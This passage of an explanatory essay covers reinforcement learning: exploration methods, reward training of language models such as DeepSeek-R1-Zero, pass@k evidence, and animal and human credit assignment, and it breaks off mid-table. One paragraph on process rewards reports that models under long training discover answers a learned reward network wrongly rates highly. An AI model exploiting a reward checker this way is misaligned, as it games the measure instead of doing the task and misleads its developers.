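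A course in mathematics would not fit into 26 bytes. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already contained the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. They offer this as one theory, but other results in the paper fit it. Larger models, which presumably contain more knowledge, needed smaller updates. Llama 3 models needed updates about ten times larger than Qwen models did, and hardly improved with fewer than five adjustable numbers. Qwen's earlier training may have included similar problems, in which case some of the rewarded behaviour was recall. All the experiments involved mathematics, so results may differ in other subjects.

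Karpathy's complaint and this reply are compatible. A few bits can select an ability that a model already has, but they can't specify a complicated new one. His complaint about inefficiency also stands, since a minute of work is a lot for one bit, even a useful one. The reply does weaken the common inference that a large improvement after training by reward must mean the model learned a great deal from the rewards.

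### How agents generate candidates

An agent that starts with no useful abilities needs another source of candidate behaviours. Suppose it has to get through 20 rooms to reach a reward. Each room has two doors, one leading onward and the other back to the start.

The simplest generator is random noise. The agent usually takes the action it currently thinks best, but perhaps one time in ten it picks at random. This works well when reward is close by, because one lucky random action is enough to find it. In the 20 rooms, an agent that chooses doors at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (1 in 2²⁰). An agent with fixed habits can do even worse. If it always prefers the wrong door and acts randomly one time in ten, it takes the right door only 5% of the time, and gets through even five rooms in a row only about once in 3.2 million attempts.

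The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* became a standard example of this failure. The player has to climb ladders, avoid a rolling skull and fetch a key before scoring any points. DeepMind's 2015 program, which explored by taking random actions, mastered many other Atari games but scored nothing in this one.

A novelty bonus is an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. One common form is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has been in that situation. The agent earns a bonus of 1 the first time it enters a room, but only 0.01 the 10,000th time. It therefore learns to repeat the choices that lead to the newest room. This can guide it along the row long before it finds the real reward, roughly as the clicks guide someone opening the lock.

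The method depends on measuring the right kind of novelty. An agent that seeks whatever it cannot predict may stop in front of a television showing random static, because it can never predict the next picture. The bonus also shrinks as places become familiar. An agent exploring two rows of rooms may leave the first half explored, switch to the second, and later fail to return to the unexplored part of the first because the familiar rooms leading there no longer give enough bonus.

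Go-Explore, which researchers at Uber introduced in 2019, deals with this by keeping a list of the situations the agent has reached and how it reached them. The agent picks a promising situation from the list, returns to it directly, and then explores from there. If it always returns to the newest room and guesses a door, it needs two attempts per room on average, or 40 in total. Even if it picks rooms from its list at random, it needs only about 420 attempts. The method produced very high scores on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

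Returning is easy in a computer game, where the program can restore a saved position, but a robot that has dropped a glass cannot go back to the moment before. An agent can instead learn to retrace its steps, though this takes more training and may fail when the world is unpredictable. Someone also has to decide when two situations count as the same. If the agent treats every slightly different picture as new, its list grows very long, but if it groups too many together, it may overlook the one that matters. The method also doesn't help with the lock, because no wrong code is a better starting point than any other.

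AlphaZero, the program that learned chess, shogi and Go, generates candidates by searching ahead. In a typical chess position a player has about 35 legal moves, so the next four moves, counting both players', allow about 1.5 million lines of play. AlphaZero's learned policy gives each move a probability, and the search concentrates on the likely ones. If the policy narrows each position to three serious candidates, only 81 lines remain. The program then uses a learned value to estimate who is winning at the end of each line, so it tests its moves before playing one, as in Dennett's inner environment.

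At each position in the search, the program examines the move with the highest total of two terms:

average result so far + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the probability that the policy gives the move, N is the number of times the search has passed through the position, n is the number of times it has tried the move, and c is a constant. The second term makes the program look at moves that the policy gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried. After a game, training adjusts the policy towards the moves that the search favoured, and the value towards the game's result. The next search then starts with better candidates. This is a working example of Simon's selective generator, whose selectivity comes from earlier rounds of testing.

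The same selectivity can make the search miss a good move. With c at 1 and N at 800, an untried move with a probability of 0.1 gets a bonus of 2.8, while one with a probability of 0.0001 gets 0.003. The search may never examine the second move, however good it is, and would then provide no evidence for raising its probability in training. AlphaZero's designers added random noise to the policy's probabilities during training to reduce this risk.

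The search also needs to predict what each move leads to. AlphaZero has the exact rules of the game, but an agent in a kitchen or a market has no such rules, and its prediction errors accumulate as it looks further ahead. The rules of chess also determine which moves are legal, so the policy only has to rank a few dozen candidates. The next line of a mathematical proof could be almost any statement, so the system has to generate plausible lines before a search can choose between them.

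## Language models as the source of candidates

A language model can propose lines of a proof because it has learned from an enormous amount of text what tends to come next. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before any training by reward. Given the start of a proof, the base model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, and nearly all are gibberish. The base model puts most of its probability on the tiny fraction that resemble something a person might write, and a few of those may be correct proofs.

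Because the language model already produces some answers worth rewarding, developers can use a very simple reward on quite hard problems. This also makes it difficult to tell how much of the resulting ability came from the reward.

### The training loop

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means rewards that a program can work out by checking an answer. One round of training has four steps:

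1. The model writes several answers to the same question. They differ because the program picks each token partly at random.
2. A checker marks each answer right or wrong. In mathematics it compares the final result with a stored one, and in programming it runs the code on a set of tests.
3. An update makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, usually by GRPO or a similar group comparison.
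4. The updated model writes the answers for the next round.

Suppose the question is what the whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to. One answer adds them one by one and makes a mistake, so its total is wrong. A second pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, and gets 5,050. A third makes two mistakes that cancel out and also gets 5,050. The checker gives the second and third answers the same reward because it checks only the result. Someone has to supply the correct result or the tests, but not a worked solution.

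### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known example of learning to reason by reward is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They began with DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual stage in which a model first learns from worked examples, because they suspected that human solutions might limit the kinds of reasoning it would try.

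The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. It did not depend on how the model reasoned. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers.

Guo and colleagues tracked the model's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. Its average score for a single answer rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When it answered each question many times and gave its most common result, it scored 86.7%. Many early accounts, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give the single-answer score as 71.0%, not 77.9%.

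The answers also grew much longer, and the model more often checked its work, went back over a step or tried another approach. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in these passages. Guo and colleagues call this an "aha moment" and say that the model developed its strategies by itself, given the right incentives.

The reward clearly favoured these habits, since the result was its only basis for separating careful answers from careless ones. But the growth in length was partly due to the researchers, who doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps. Both the score and the average length then jumped.

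DeepSeek also trained the same base model in the conventional way, with worked examples followed by reinforcement learning, to produce DeepSeek-V3. The longer preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares the two:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | 43.2% | 88.1% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 59.1% | 75.8% |
| Competitive programming problems | 36.2% | 50.0% |
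| Editing code in several languages | 49.6% | 12.2% |
| Following detailed instructions | 86.1% | 46.6% |

R1-Zero did far better on tasks where a program could check the final answer than on things the reward didn't cover. On the instruction test it scored below its base model, which got 58.6%. It also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek corrected these faults in R1, partly by training on about 800,000 examples of good answers, most of which R1-Zero's successors had written.

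### What the base model already knew

R1-Zero's reward training included no worked solutions, but its base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, had already been trained on a great many. Its training data contained 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a lot of mathematics and code. The preprint says that this exposure lets the model generate "plausible solution candidates", from which reinforcement learning can pick out the good ones. Some of the web pages in the training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may also have learned indirectly from other powerful systems.

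This is another example of Simon's selective generator, but it draws on a library instead of earlier rounds of testing. The starting score of 15.6% was high enough for reward to work well. A model with that chance of getting each question right would produce at least one correct answer in 16 about 93% of the time. If the chance were one in a thousand, all 16 answers would be wrong about 98% of the time, and the model would then learn nothing from comparing them.

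Even the habit of checking may come from the base model. People who write about mathematics sometimes notice a mistake, so a model that predicts their writing will sometimes do the same. Reward would then have made an existing habit more frequent rather than inventing it. That is still learning, and it made a very large difference to the score.

### Counting more than one try

A single-answer score cannot distinguish a model that has gained an ability from one that uses an old ability more reliably. Researchers therefore often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If each answer to a question is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

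pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A test's score is the average over its questions. Suppose a test has two questions, and a base model answers the first correctly 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training by reward, it answers the first correctly 90% of the time and never answers the second correctly.

| Answers per question | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
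| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | Almost 100% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for anyone who wants a single answer, but it can no longer solve one of the two questions. The base model can solve both if it has enough tries.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in real models. They compared base and reward-trained versions of Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on six sets of mathematics problems. The trained versions did better when each model had one try or a few, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart with 128 tries each. Another trained model began almost 30 points ahead of its base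 model on AIME problems but lost that lead as the number of tries grew.

Large numbers of tries also allow lucky guesses. The answer to an AIME question is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@1024 of about 64% without doing any mathematics. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They found at least one answer with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 hard school maths problems that the base model had solved, and for five of six AIME problems, leaving aside one unclear case. The AIME sample is small, but programming tests support the same conclusion, since code can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck. The curves crossed in the same way on programming tests and on problems with pictures.

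The base model could solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers, and found that they resembled answers it already tended to write. They tested only two problems this way, so the result adds little to the comparison of pass@k.

During one training run, the average score for a single answer on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. Generating 32 answers per question in training instead of 8 helped slightly, as did making the trained model's choices more random during testing, but neither put it ahead of the base model at large k.

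Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes good answers more frequent but adds no new ways of reasoning, so the base model limits what the training can achieve. All six reinforcement learning algorithms they tested fell well short of that limit, leaving the trained model's single-answer score more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

They found no such limit with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every number of tries they tested. Those answers gave the smaller model full solutions to imitate. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned from reward, so reinforcement learning in one model can supply new candidates to another.

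### Whether reward can add an ability

A model that solves a problem only once in 256 tries can't solve it in the ordinary sense. Pass@k also depends on someone being able to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. This is easy with a good set of tests but often difficult in mathematics, where checking a long argument may take as much skill as writing it.

Greater reliability can also make new things possible. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a base model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it will solve the whole problem about once in 170,000 tries. If training on shorter problems raises its success at each step to 95%, it will solve the long problem 60% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but no realistic number of tries would have shown that it could solve the whole problem. This argument depends on shorter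 problems being available, because the base model would almost never earn a reward on the long one.

A 2025 experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues supports this. They trained a language model on simple operations that transform strings of letters, then rewarded it for applying two of them in a row. The model learned to combine pairs it had not practised together, and it also improved on longer chains. The task was artificial, and the researchers knew exactly which skills the model had beforehand, much as Epstein did with his pigeons. With mathematical problems, researchers rarely have a list of the skills required.

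In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) found that models solve more problems in a given number of tries when the question comes with a list of simpler sub-questions. They infer that the models already have the necessary knowledge but fail to put it together. This is plausible, although a good sub-question also gives away part of the solution, since knowing what to work out first is often the hard part.

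In their method, a second copy of the same model writes the sub-questions and earns a reward if they lead to at least one correct solution. The first copy uses these sub-questions on questions it mostly fails, then learns from its successful answers to solve the questions without help. All the training signals come from checked answers, and no stronger model is involved. Rewards can therefore improve the model that generates candidates, as well as select among the candidates, if the original model sometimes produces a useful sub-question.

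Longer training may matter too. In 2025, researchers at Nvidia published ProRL, a method they used to train a small model for much longer than usual on a wide range of tasks. They reported that the trained model could solve some problems on which its base model failed every time. This is direct evidence against a fixed limit, but failing every time in a finite test does not prove that the base model had no chance of solving them. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would fail 256 times in a row about 8% of the time.

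The results of Yue and colleagues are therefore good evidence about the training methods they tested, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general. Their main experiments used models of up to 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's model had 671 billion. They acknowledge that with longer or larger-scale training, a model might eventually surpass its base model. They also suggest that models might need better ways of exploring, or many rounds of interaction with an environment instead of one answer per question.

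A finished model's strong result in mathematics may depend on the text the model read, on worked examples, on training by reward, or on the number of tries it had. Outsiders can separate their effects only if the developer gives details of each stage. DeepSeek disclosed the base model's starting score, the rewards and the amount of training, which is enough to attribute most of the rise from 15.6% to 77.9% to training by reward. These details do not show how many of the newly solved problems the base model could have solved in 256 tries.

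### Helping the model to its first success

If the generator is the bottleneck, improving it during training should help more than changing the reward. Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*. They began by putting two solved examples before half the training questions, then gradually reduced that share to zero. The reward stayed the same throughout, and the models had no examples in the final test.

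One task was to sort made-up words alphabetically. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model succeeded 1.3% of the time before training. Ordinary training by reward raised this to 53.3%, and training with the temporary examples raised it to 75.7%. Showing the untrained model examples raised its score to only 8.7%, so most of the improvement required the rewards.

The examples made a larger relative difference in Q, a programming language used in finance that looks quite unlike the common ones. The researchers began with a model that had already read a good deal of Q code:

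| Training | Valid Q code | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| None, with examples in the question | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Reward only | 89.1% | 5.0% |
| Reward, with temporary examples | 80.9% | 26.3% |

Reward alone taught the model to write code that would run, but rarely code that solved the problem. When the examples were added, its code ran slightly less often but solved about five times as many problems. Neither the examples nor the reward achieved much alone. The examples helped the model write a few correct programs, and the reward then made such programs common.

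With another reinforcement learning algorithm, the temporary examples made the Qwen model worse at two of five tasks. In the word and puzzle tasks, GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, had written the reasoning in the examples, so the trained model learned partly from GPT-5.2. The results do not include pass@k for large k, so they cannot show whether the untrained model might have solved the same problems with enough tries.

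### Rewards that contain no information

Some models can apparently improve even when the reward is useless. *Spurious Rewards* (Rulin Shao and colleagues, 2025) reported that certain Qwen models became much better at mathematics after training with random rewards or with rewards for wrong answers. Other model families, including Llama, gained little or nothing from the same training.

Williams's rule gives no reason to expect this, because the effects of a reward unrelated to the answer average to zero, just as a baseline's do. Shao and colleagues suggested that it results from the limits that practical algorithms put on how far one update can change the model, which can favour answers that are already common. The Qwen models often worked through problems in computer code, which tended to go with correct answers, and training made them do so more often.

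On this account the improvement came from the base model, since the random rewards contained no information about mathematics. Rewards can still be useful, since a reward for correct answers worked better than a random one, and random rewards would not have taught Llama much. But a higher score for a Qwen model does not by itself prove that the model learned from the content of its rewards, so a careful experiment needs a comparison with random rewards or a second family of models. Agashe and colleagues included Llama partly for this reason, and found that their method helped it too. Most of the mathematical models that Yue and colleagues tested were versions of Qwen, so their results might also differ in other families.

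### How the cost depends on the base model

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, work out how many rewards a model needs. Let α (alpha) be the base model's chance of writing the right answer to a question. If α is reasonably large, a version of the policy-gradient rule can reduce the chance of error to ε (epsilon) with a number of rewards that grows roughly in proportion to

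(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

Here γ measures how clearly the right next token stands out from the wrong ones, and is unrelated to the discount in earlier sections. The formula leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that essentially no method can do better in the worst case.

The first term is the number of tries a model needs, on average, to write the right answer once, which is 1/α if its chance on each try is α. The second is the number it needs to become reliable. If the target is an error of 1%, the two terms add up to 120 for a model that starts with a chance of 1 in 20. For one that starts at 1 in 10,000, they add up to 10,100, nearly all of it from finding the right answer.

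The chance of guessing the correct answer without any knowledge shrinks very quickly as the answer gets longer. If an answer has N tokens and each could be any of v possibilities, a blind guess succeeds with probability α = 1/vᴺ. The lock has v = 10 and N = 4. For an answer of 40 tokens with v = 10, 1/α is 10⁴⁰. If a base model does much better than blind guessing on a question, learning needs a manageable number of rewards, however long the answer is. If it does hardly better, the number of rewards may grow exponentially with length.

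A model's coverage, the probability it gives to correct answers, usually varies a great deal between questions. Suppose a model has a fair chance of answering 90% of questions correctly and almost no chance on the rest. Training with rewards for the final answer can then bring its overall error down to about 10% quite quickly, but may make almost no progress after that. In a simulation by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, the error leveled off this way, and the model still had almost no chance on the questions where it had started with almost none.

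The theorems assume a much simpler learner than a real language model. Its features, the way it represents text, are fixed, and only a final linear layer learns to turn them into probabilities. The theorems also assume that each question has exactly one correct answer, down to the last token. Real questions usually have many, which raises the chance of finding one. A real model's features also change during training, so success on easier questions might improve its chances on harder ones more than the theorems allow. The exponential bound is a worst case and need not apply to every hard question. But the theorems do show that a better update rule cannot always make up for a poor generator.

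### Rewarding each step

An outcome reward scores only the final answer, while a process reward scores each intermediate step. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that, in their setting, process rewards avoid exponential growth in the number of rewards needed. The learner can check after each token whether the answer is correct so far, so it doesn't have to guess the whole answer at once. The number of rewards then grows in proportion to the answer's length times a factor that depends on the base model's chance of choosing each correct token. Even when the base model does no better than random guessing, this factor grows only in proportion to the number of possible tokens. In their simulation, process rewards began to improve performance on the questions where it had stayed near zero.

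Checking each step gives the learner feedback along the way, like a lock whose dials click when they are set correctly, but it is hard to find a checker that can recognise progress. In the theorem, each question has one correct answer, so a correct beginning always leads towards it, whereas a valid step in an ordinary proof can lead nowhere. A program that checks logic can confirm that the step follows from the earlier ones, but it usually can't tell whether the step will be useful. To judge that, the checker needs some of the ability that the learner is trying to acquire.

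Developers can train another neural network to estimate whether a step is promising. Guo and colleagues decided not to use a network to judge either steps or final answers when training R1-Zero to reason. They had found that during long training a model tends to discover answers that such a network wrongly rates highly. Retraining the network to correct its mistakes would also have taken a lot of computing power. A simple checker of final answers gives less information but is much harder to exploit.

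### Losing good answers during training

The guarantee for outcome rewards also requires the model that writes the training answers to keep a chance of at least α throughout training. A good base model provides that chance only at the start. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that this chance can disappear even while the average reward keeps rising.

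A small example shows how. A model gives a 10% probability to an excellent answer with a reward of 1, and 50% to a decent answer with a reward of 0.9. The remaining 40% is spread over hundreds of worthless answers with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.55. With a learning rate of 1, REINFORCE changes the score of each answer, on average, by its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average:

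- excellent answer: 0.1 × (1 − 0.55) = 0.045
- decent answer: 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.55) = 0.175

Both scores rise, but the decent answer's rises almost four times as much because the model writes it more often. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the excellent answer's probability falls from 10% to about 9.5%. The average reward still rises to 0.58, so someone watching only the reward would think training was going well.

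Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the best answer starts with a probability of at least one in six, then becomes exponentially rare before it recovers. Training almost stops while the answer is rare, because the model hardly ever writes the answer it needs to learn from. This happens even when every update follows the exact average gradient, so unlucky sampling isn't the cause.

With one question and answers marked only right or wrong, the average reward is the chance of a right answer, so the two cannot move in opposite directions. With many questions, a model's average reward can rise because it gains on easy questions, even as it loses its small chance of solving hard ones. This would produce the pattern that Yue and colleagues saw, in which the single-answer score rose and pass@256 fell, though the theorem does not prove that their models failed for this reason.

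A common precaution is to penalise the model for moving too far from its base model. Huang and colleagues show that this does not solve the problem, because a strong penalty prevents the model from improving much, while one weak enough to allow real improvement also allows the best answer to become very rare. When Yue and colleagues added a weak penalty, the single-answer score stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower.

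Huang and colleagues propose to keep the penalty strong but regularly replace the reference with the latest version of the model. Each stage allows only a small change, which protects the rarer good answers, but these changes can add up to a large one. For a simplified learner with fixed features, they prove that several training methods with such resets avoid the exponential delay, and that the amount of training needed depends on the base model's original coverage.

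Developers were already using resets before this proof. DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference model every 400 steps, and ProRL also used resets. This may partly explain why ProRL's long training kept improving the model, although ProRL also differed from earlier work in its tasks and duration. Resets help a model keep the good answers it can already find, but they don't supply answers to questions that the base model had almost no chance of answering.

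## Which features and steps get the credit

Credit assignment means working out which features, actions or steps were responsible for a reward. When a model writes a correct proof, it gets one reward for the whole proof, including any irrelevant or wrong lines. A cat that escapes from a puzzle box has a similar problem. It pressed a lever while standing in a certain corner, facing a certain way, with a certain noise outside, and it has to work out which of these led to its escape.

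### Minsky's million decisions

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Minsky (1961) described the problem for programs that play chess or write other programs. Such a program can tell whether it succeeded, but each success follows a vast number of internal decisions. Minsky thought that giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit would work only if the decisions were largely independent of one another, and that machines that divided credit this way were correspondingly weak at solving problems.

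His example of failure is a program by Friedberg that tried to learn to program a very simple computer. One task was to compute the AND of two bits, which is 1 only if both bits are 1. A generator produced random programs of 64 instructions, and when a program succeeded, its instructions became more likely to appear in the same places in later programs. The system learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but it took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have.

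Minsky blamed credit assignment. Instructions work in groups, so an instruction that fetches a bit is useful only if another one then does something with it. Rewarding each instruction separately ignores this. Friedberg and his colleagues modified the system until it was only a little worse than chance, but Minsky suspected that the changes helped only by making the search more random. Friedberg's group had real success when it broke the problem into parts and solved them in order, a method that used no reinforcement.

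Minsky also quotes Allen Newell, another AI pioneer, who doubted that "win, lose, or draw" carries enough information for a program to learn anything in the time available. Newell wanted programs to set themselves subgoals and reinforce each one separately. AlphaZero's only reward comes at the end of a game, but its search and learned values give it feedback at every move, and it played millions of games. Its success therefore doesn't clearly refute Newell.

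### Twenty features of a room

Suppose the lock with four dials has two possible codes. The learner knows both, but only one works on a given day. The room has 20 features with two values each, such as whether the lamp is on and whether the curtain is open. The first code works when the lamp is on, and the second works when it is off. The other 19 features vary at random and have nothing to do with the lock.

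Under the law of effect, a rewarded action becomes more likely in the same situation, but the law doesn't specify how much of the room counts as part of that situation. If a learner treats every arrangement of the room as a separate situation, it faces 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 of them. After 1,000 tries, the chance that it has met the next arrangement before is still less than one in 1,000. A learner that attends only to the lamp faces two situations, and it can learn what to do in both from a single try, because if the first code works with the lamp on, the second must work with the lamp off.

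A learner can also do well without knowing about the lamp if it assumes that exactly one feature matters. It then starts with 40 hypotheses, because each of the 20 features could indicate the codes in either of two ways. Each try rules out about half of the remaining wrong hypotheses, so after ten tries an average of 0.04 are left. The learner needs so few tries because of its assumption, which is an inductive bias, and not because the reward contains extra information.

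### Blocking

In 1972, the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how several cues share the credit for one reward:

change in V(cue) = α × β × (R − ΣV)

V(cue) is how strongly the cue predicts the reward, R is the size of the reward, and ΣV is the sum of the predictions of all the cues present. α is the salience of the cue, and β is a learning rate that depends on the reward. The part in brackets is a prediction error shared by all the cues.

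The rule explains blocking, which the psychologist Leon Kamin had discovered in rats a few years earlier. Suppose food has followed a tone so often that the tone's V has reached 1, the size of the reward. The experimenter then adds a light, and food follows the tone and light together. The light's V starts at 0, so the prediction error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0. The light's V therefore stays at 0, even though food follows the light every time.

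An animal that encounters the tone and light together from the start learns about both. The first error is 1, so with α × β at 0.2 for each cue, each V rises to 0.2. The second error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so each V rises by another 0.12, to 0.32. Both settle at 0.5.

Blocking is usually a sensible way to assign credit, because the light adds no information once the animal has learned about the tone. But it also makes early luck matter a lot. If the light were the real cause and the tone only happened to come with it, an animal that had already credited the tone would have no reason to reconsider until one appeared without the other.

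The rule divides credit according to each cue's salience, α, but someone who applies the rule has to supply α, and rewards never change it. If the tone's α is three times the light's, the tone's changes are three times as large as the light's, and the two finish at 0.75 and 0.25. If the light's α is 0, the light never gains any credit, however many rewards follow it.

### Two theories of learned salience

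Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals learn to attend to good predictors. When one cue predicts a reward better than the other cues present, its salience rises and theirs falls. In 1980, John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed almost the opposite, that animals attend to cues whose consequences are still uncertain. In the simplest version of their theory, a cue's salience is the size of the last prediction error made in its presence:

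α on the next trial = |R − ΣV| on this trial

Once the animal fully expects the result, the error and the salience are 0. Everyday driving makes both ideas somewhat plausible. A driver watches the traffic lights because they predict what other cars will do, but hardly notices the pedals, which are even more predictable.

Hall and Pearce had published an experiment in 1979 for which the two theories make different predictions. Rats heard a tone before a weak electric shock many times, and then heard the same tone before a stronger shock. (Both theories treat a shock in the same way as a reward.) On Mackintosh's theory, the tone had become an excellent predictor, so the rats should have learned quickly about the stronger shock. On Pearce and Hall's, the weak shock no longer surprised the rats, so they should have paid little attention to the tone and learned slowly. They did learn more slowly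 than rats that had not heard the tone with the weak shock.

Other experiments favour Mackintosh. He and Little trained pigeons on a problem in which either colour or the angle of a line, but not both, indicated where the reward was. The birds then had to solve a new problem with new colours and angles. They learned faster if the same dimension mattered again, which suggests they had learned to attend to it.

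Leong, Radulescu and colleagues (2017) report in *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments* that both theories have extensive experimental support. They describe a suggestion by Peter Dayan and colleagues that the two could be reconciled if an animal attends to the best predictors when it chooses and to the most uncertain features when it learns from the result. A driver deciding when to brake would then look at the traffic lights, but would think about the road surface after an unexpected skid.

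### Taste and illness

Some features seem to be salient to an animal before it has any relevant experience. In a 1966 experiment, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise when they licked it. Radiation or a toxin later made some of the rats ill, while others received electric shocks. When the experimenters tested the flavour separately from the light and noise, the rats that had been ill avoided the flavour but not the light and noise, and the rats that had been shocked did the reverse.

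All the rats were exposed to the same cues together, so the difference can't be due to the flavour being more noticeable in general. Salience here depends on both the cue and the outcome, which the Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot represent with a single α for each cue. It would need a separate α for each pairing, such as taste with illness or taste with shock.

Gemberling and Domjan (1982) found that rats one day old show a selectivity similar to that of adults, which is strong evidence that rats don't have to learn from ordinary meals that tastes go with stomach trouble. Evolution could have produced this bias because bad food causes illness, and an animal that linked its illness to a flash of light would probably eat the food again. People may have general biases too, since they seem to learn more readily about features that change slowly than about features that change quickly, apparently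 from the beginning of a task.

### How people find the feature that matters

Psychologists have used a simple game to study the problem in people. On each turn, the player chooses one of three objects, each with a different colour, shape and texture. One of the nine features, say red, is the target. The red object earns a point 75% of the time, and each of the others earns one 25% of the time. In one version, the players knew all this in advance except which feature was the target.

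In *Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional Environments Relies on Attention Mechanisms*, Niv, Daniel and colleagues (2015) compared six models of how people play. A statistically ideal learner would use Bayes' rule to keep a probability for each feature. A simpler learner would keep a value for each feature and use the prediction error to adjust the values of the three features it had just chosen. The best model was a simpler learner of this kind in which the values of unchosen features also faded towards zero.

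Suppose the learning rate is 0.3 and unchosen values halve on each turn. The player chooses a red triangle with dots and earns a point, which raises the value of all three features from 0 to 0.3. The player then chooses a red square with waves. The square and the waves still have values of 0, so the predicted reward is red's 0.3. A second point gives an error of 0.7, and each chosen feature gains 0.21. Red rises to 0.51 and the square and the waves to 0.21, while the triangle and the dots fall to 0.15. After two choices the learner favours red, without calculating any probabilities.

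A model may fit people's choices without describing how they learn. *Causal Model Comparison Shows That Human Representation Learning Is Not Bayesian* (Geana and Niv, 2014) therefore describes an experiment that used two models to help or hinder learning. Twenty-five students played 12 games, and a computer then fitted both models to each player's choices. In another 40 games, the computer used one of the models to estimate which colour, shape and texture the player currently thought best. It rearranged the objects accordingly on every other turn between the fourth and the thirtieth. To help, it put each of these three features in a different object, so the player could test them separately. To hinder, it put all three in one object, so a point could have come from any of them.

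This should affect learning only if the model's estimates are close to what the player believes. When the computer used the simpler model, players identified about 30% more targets in the helpful games than in the unhelpful ones. When it used the Bayesian model, the arrangement made no detectable difference. The experiment was small and compared only two models, so the simpler model may still be wrong in other ways. But it shows that people's learning depends on which features occur together, even when the rule for giving points stays the same.

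Leong and colleagues measured attention itself. Their 25 participants played a similar game in a brain scanner, with objects made up of a face, a landmark and a tool. The researchers recorded how long participants looked at each of these dimensions, estimated from brain activity which one they were attending to, and combined the two measures into three weights. They then fitted four models. Attention could affect the choice, the learning, both or neither. In the model where it affected both,

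value of an object = Σ (attention × value of the feature)

change in a feature's value = learning rate × attention × prediction error

If attention is 0.8 to the face and 0.1 each to the landmark and the tool, with a learning rate of 0.3 and an error of 1, the face's value rises by 0.24 and the other two rise by 0.03 each. Attention therefore has the same role as salience in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, except that attention changes from turn to turn.

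This model best predicted the choices of 21 of the 25 participants. Its predictions also matched brain activity better than those of the other three models in areas that earlier research had linked with value and reward prediction errors. Attention in turn depended on what participants had learned. They usually attended most to the dimension containing the feature they currently valued most, and they were more likely to switch their attention after several turns without a point. On average, they switched on about a third of the turns.

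These results favour Mackintosh's theory, but Leong and colleagues point out that the game was a poor test of Pearce and Hall's, because participants had been told to ignore the features that produced the most prediction errors. A model with separate attention weights for choosing and for seeing the result did slightly better than one with a single set, which is consistent with Dayan's proposal. The researchers measured attention but didn't manipulate it, so the results don't prove that looking at the tools made people learn about them. People might look at a dimension because they have already decided to rely on it.

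### Can reward teach attention?

One complaint about the Rescorla-Wagner rule is that it leaves salience fixed. A good reply is that perhaps reward can set salience, if people attend to whatever has brought them reward. This helps the signal claim more than the mechanism claim, because reward is still the learner's only teaching signal, but the learner needs a second rule to adjust its attention.

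In the room with 20 features, a learner could pick one of the 40 hypotheses at random, act on it until it fails, and then pick another. A wrong hypothesis about the curtain predicts the right code half the time by chance, so the learner needs two tries on average to rule it out.

| How the learner searches | Average tries to settle on the lamp |
|---|---|
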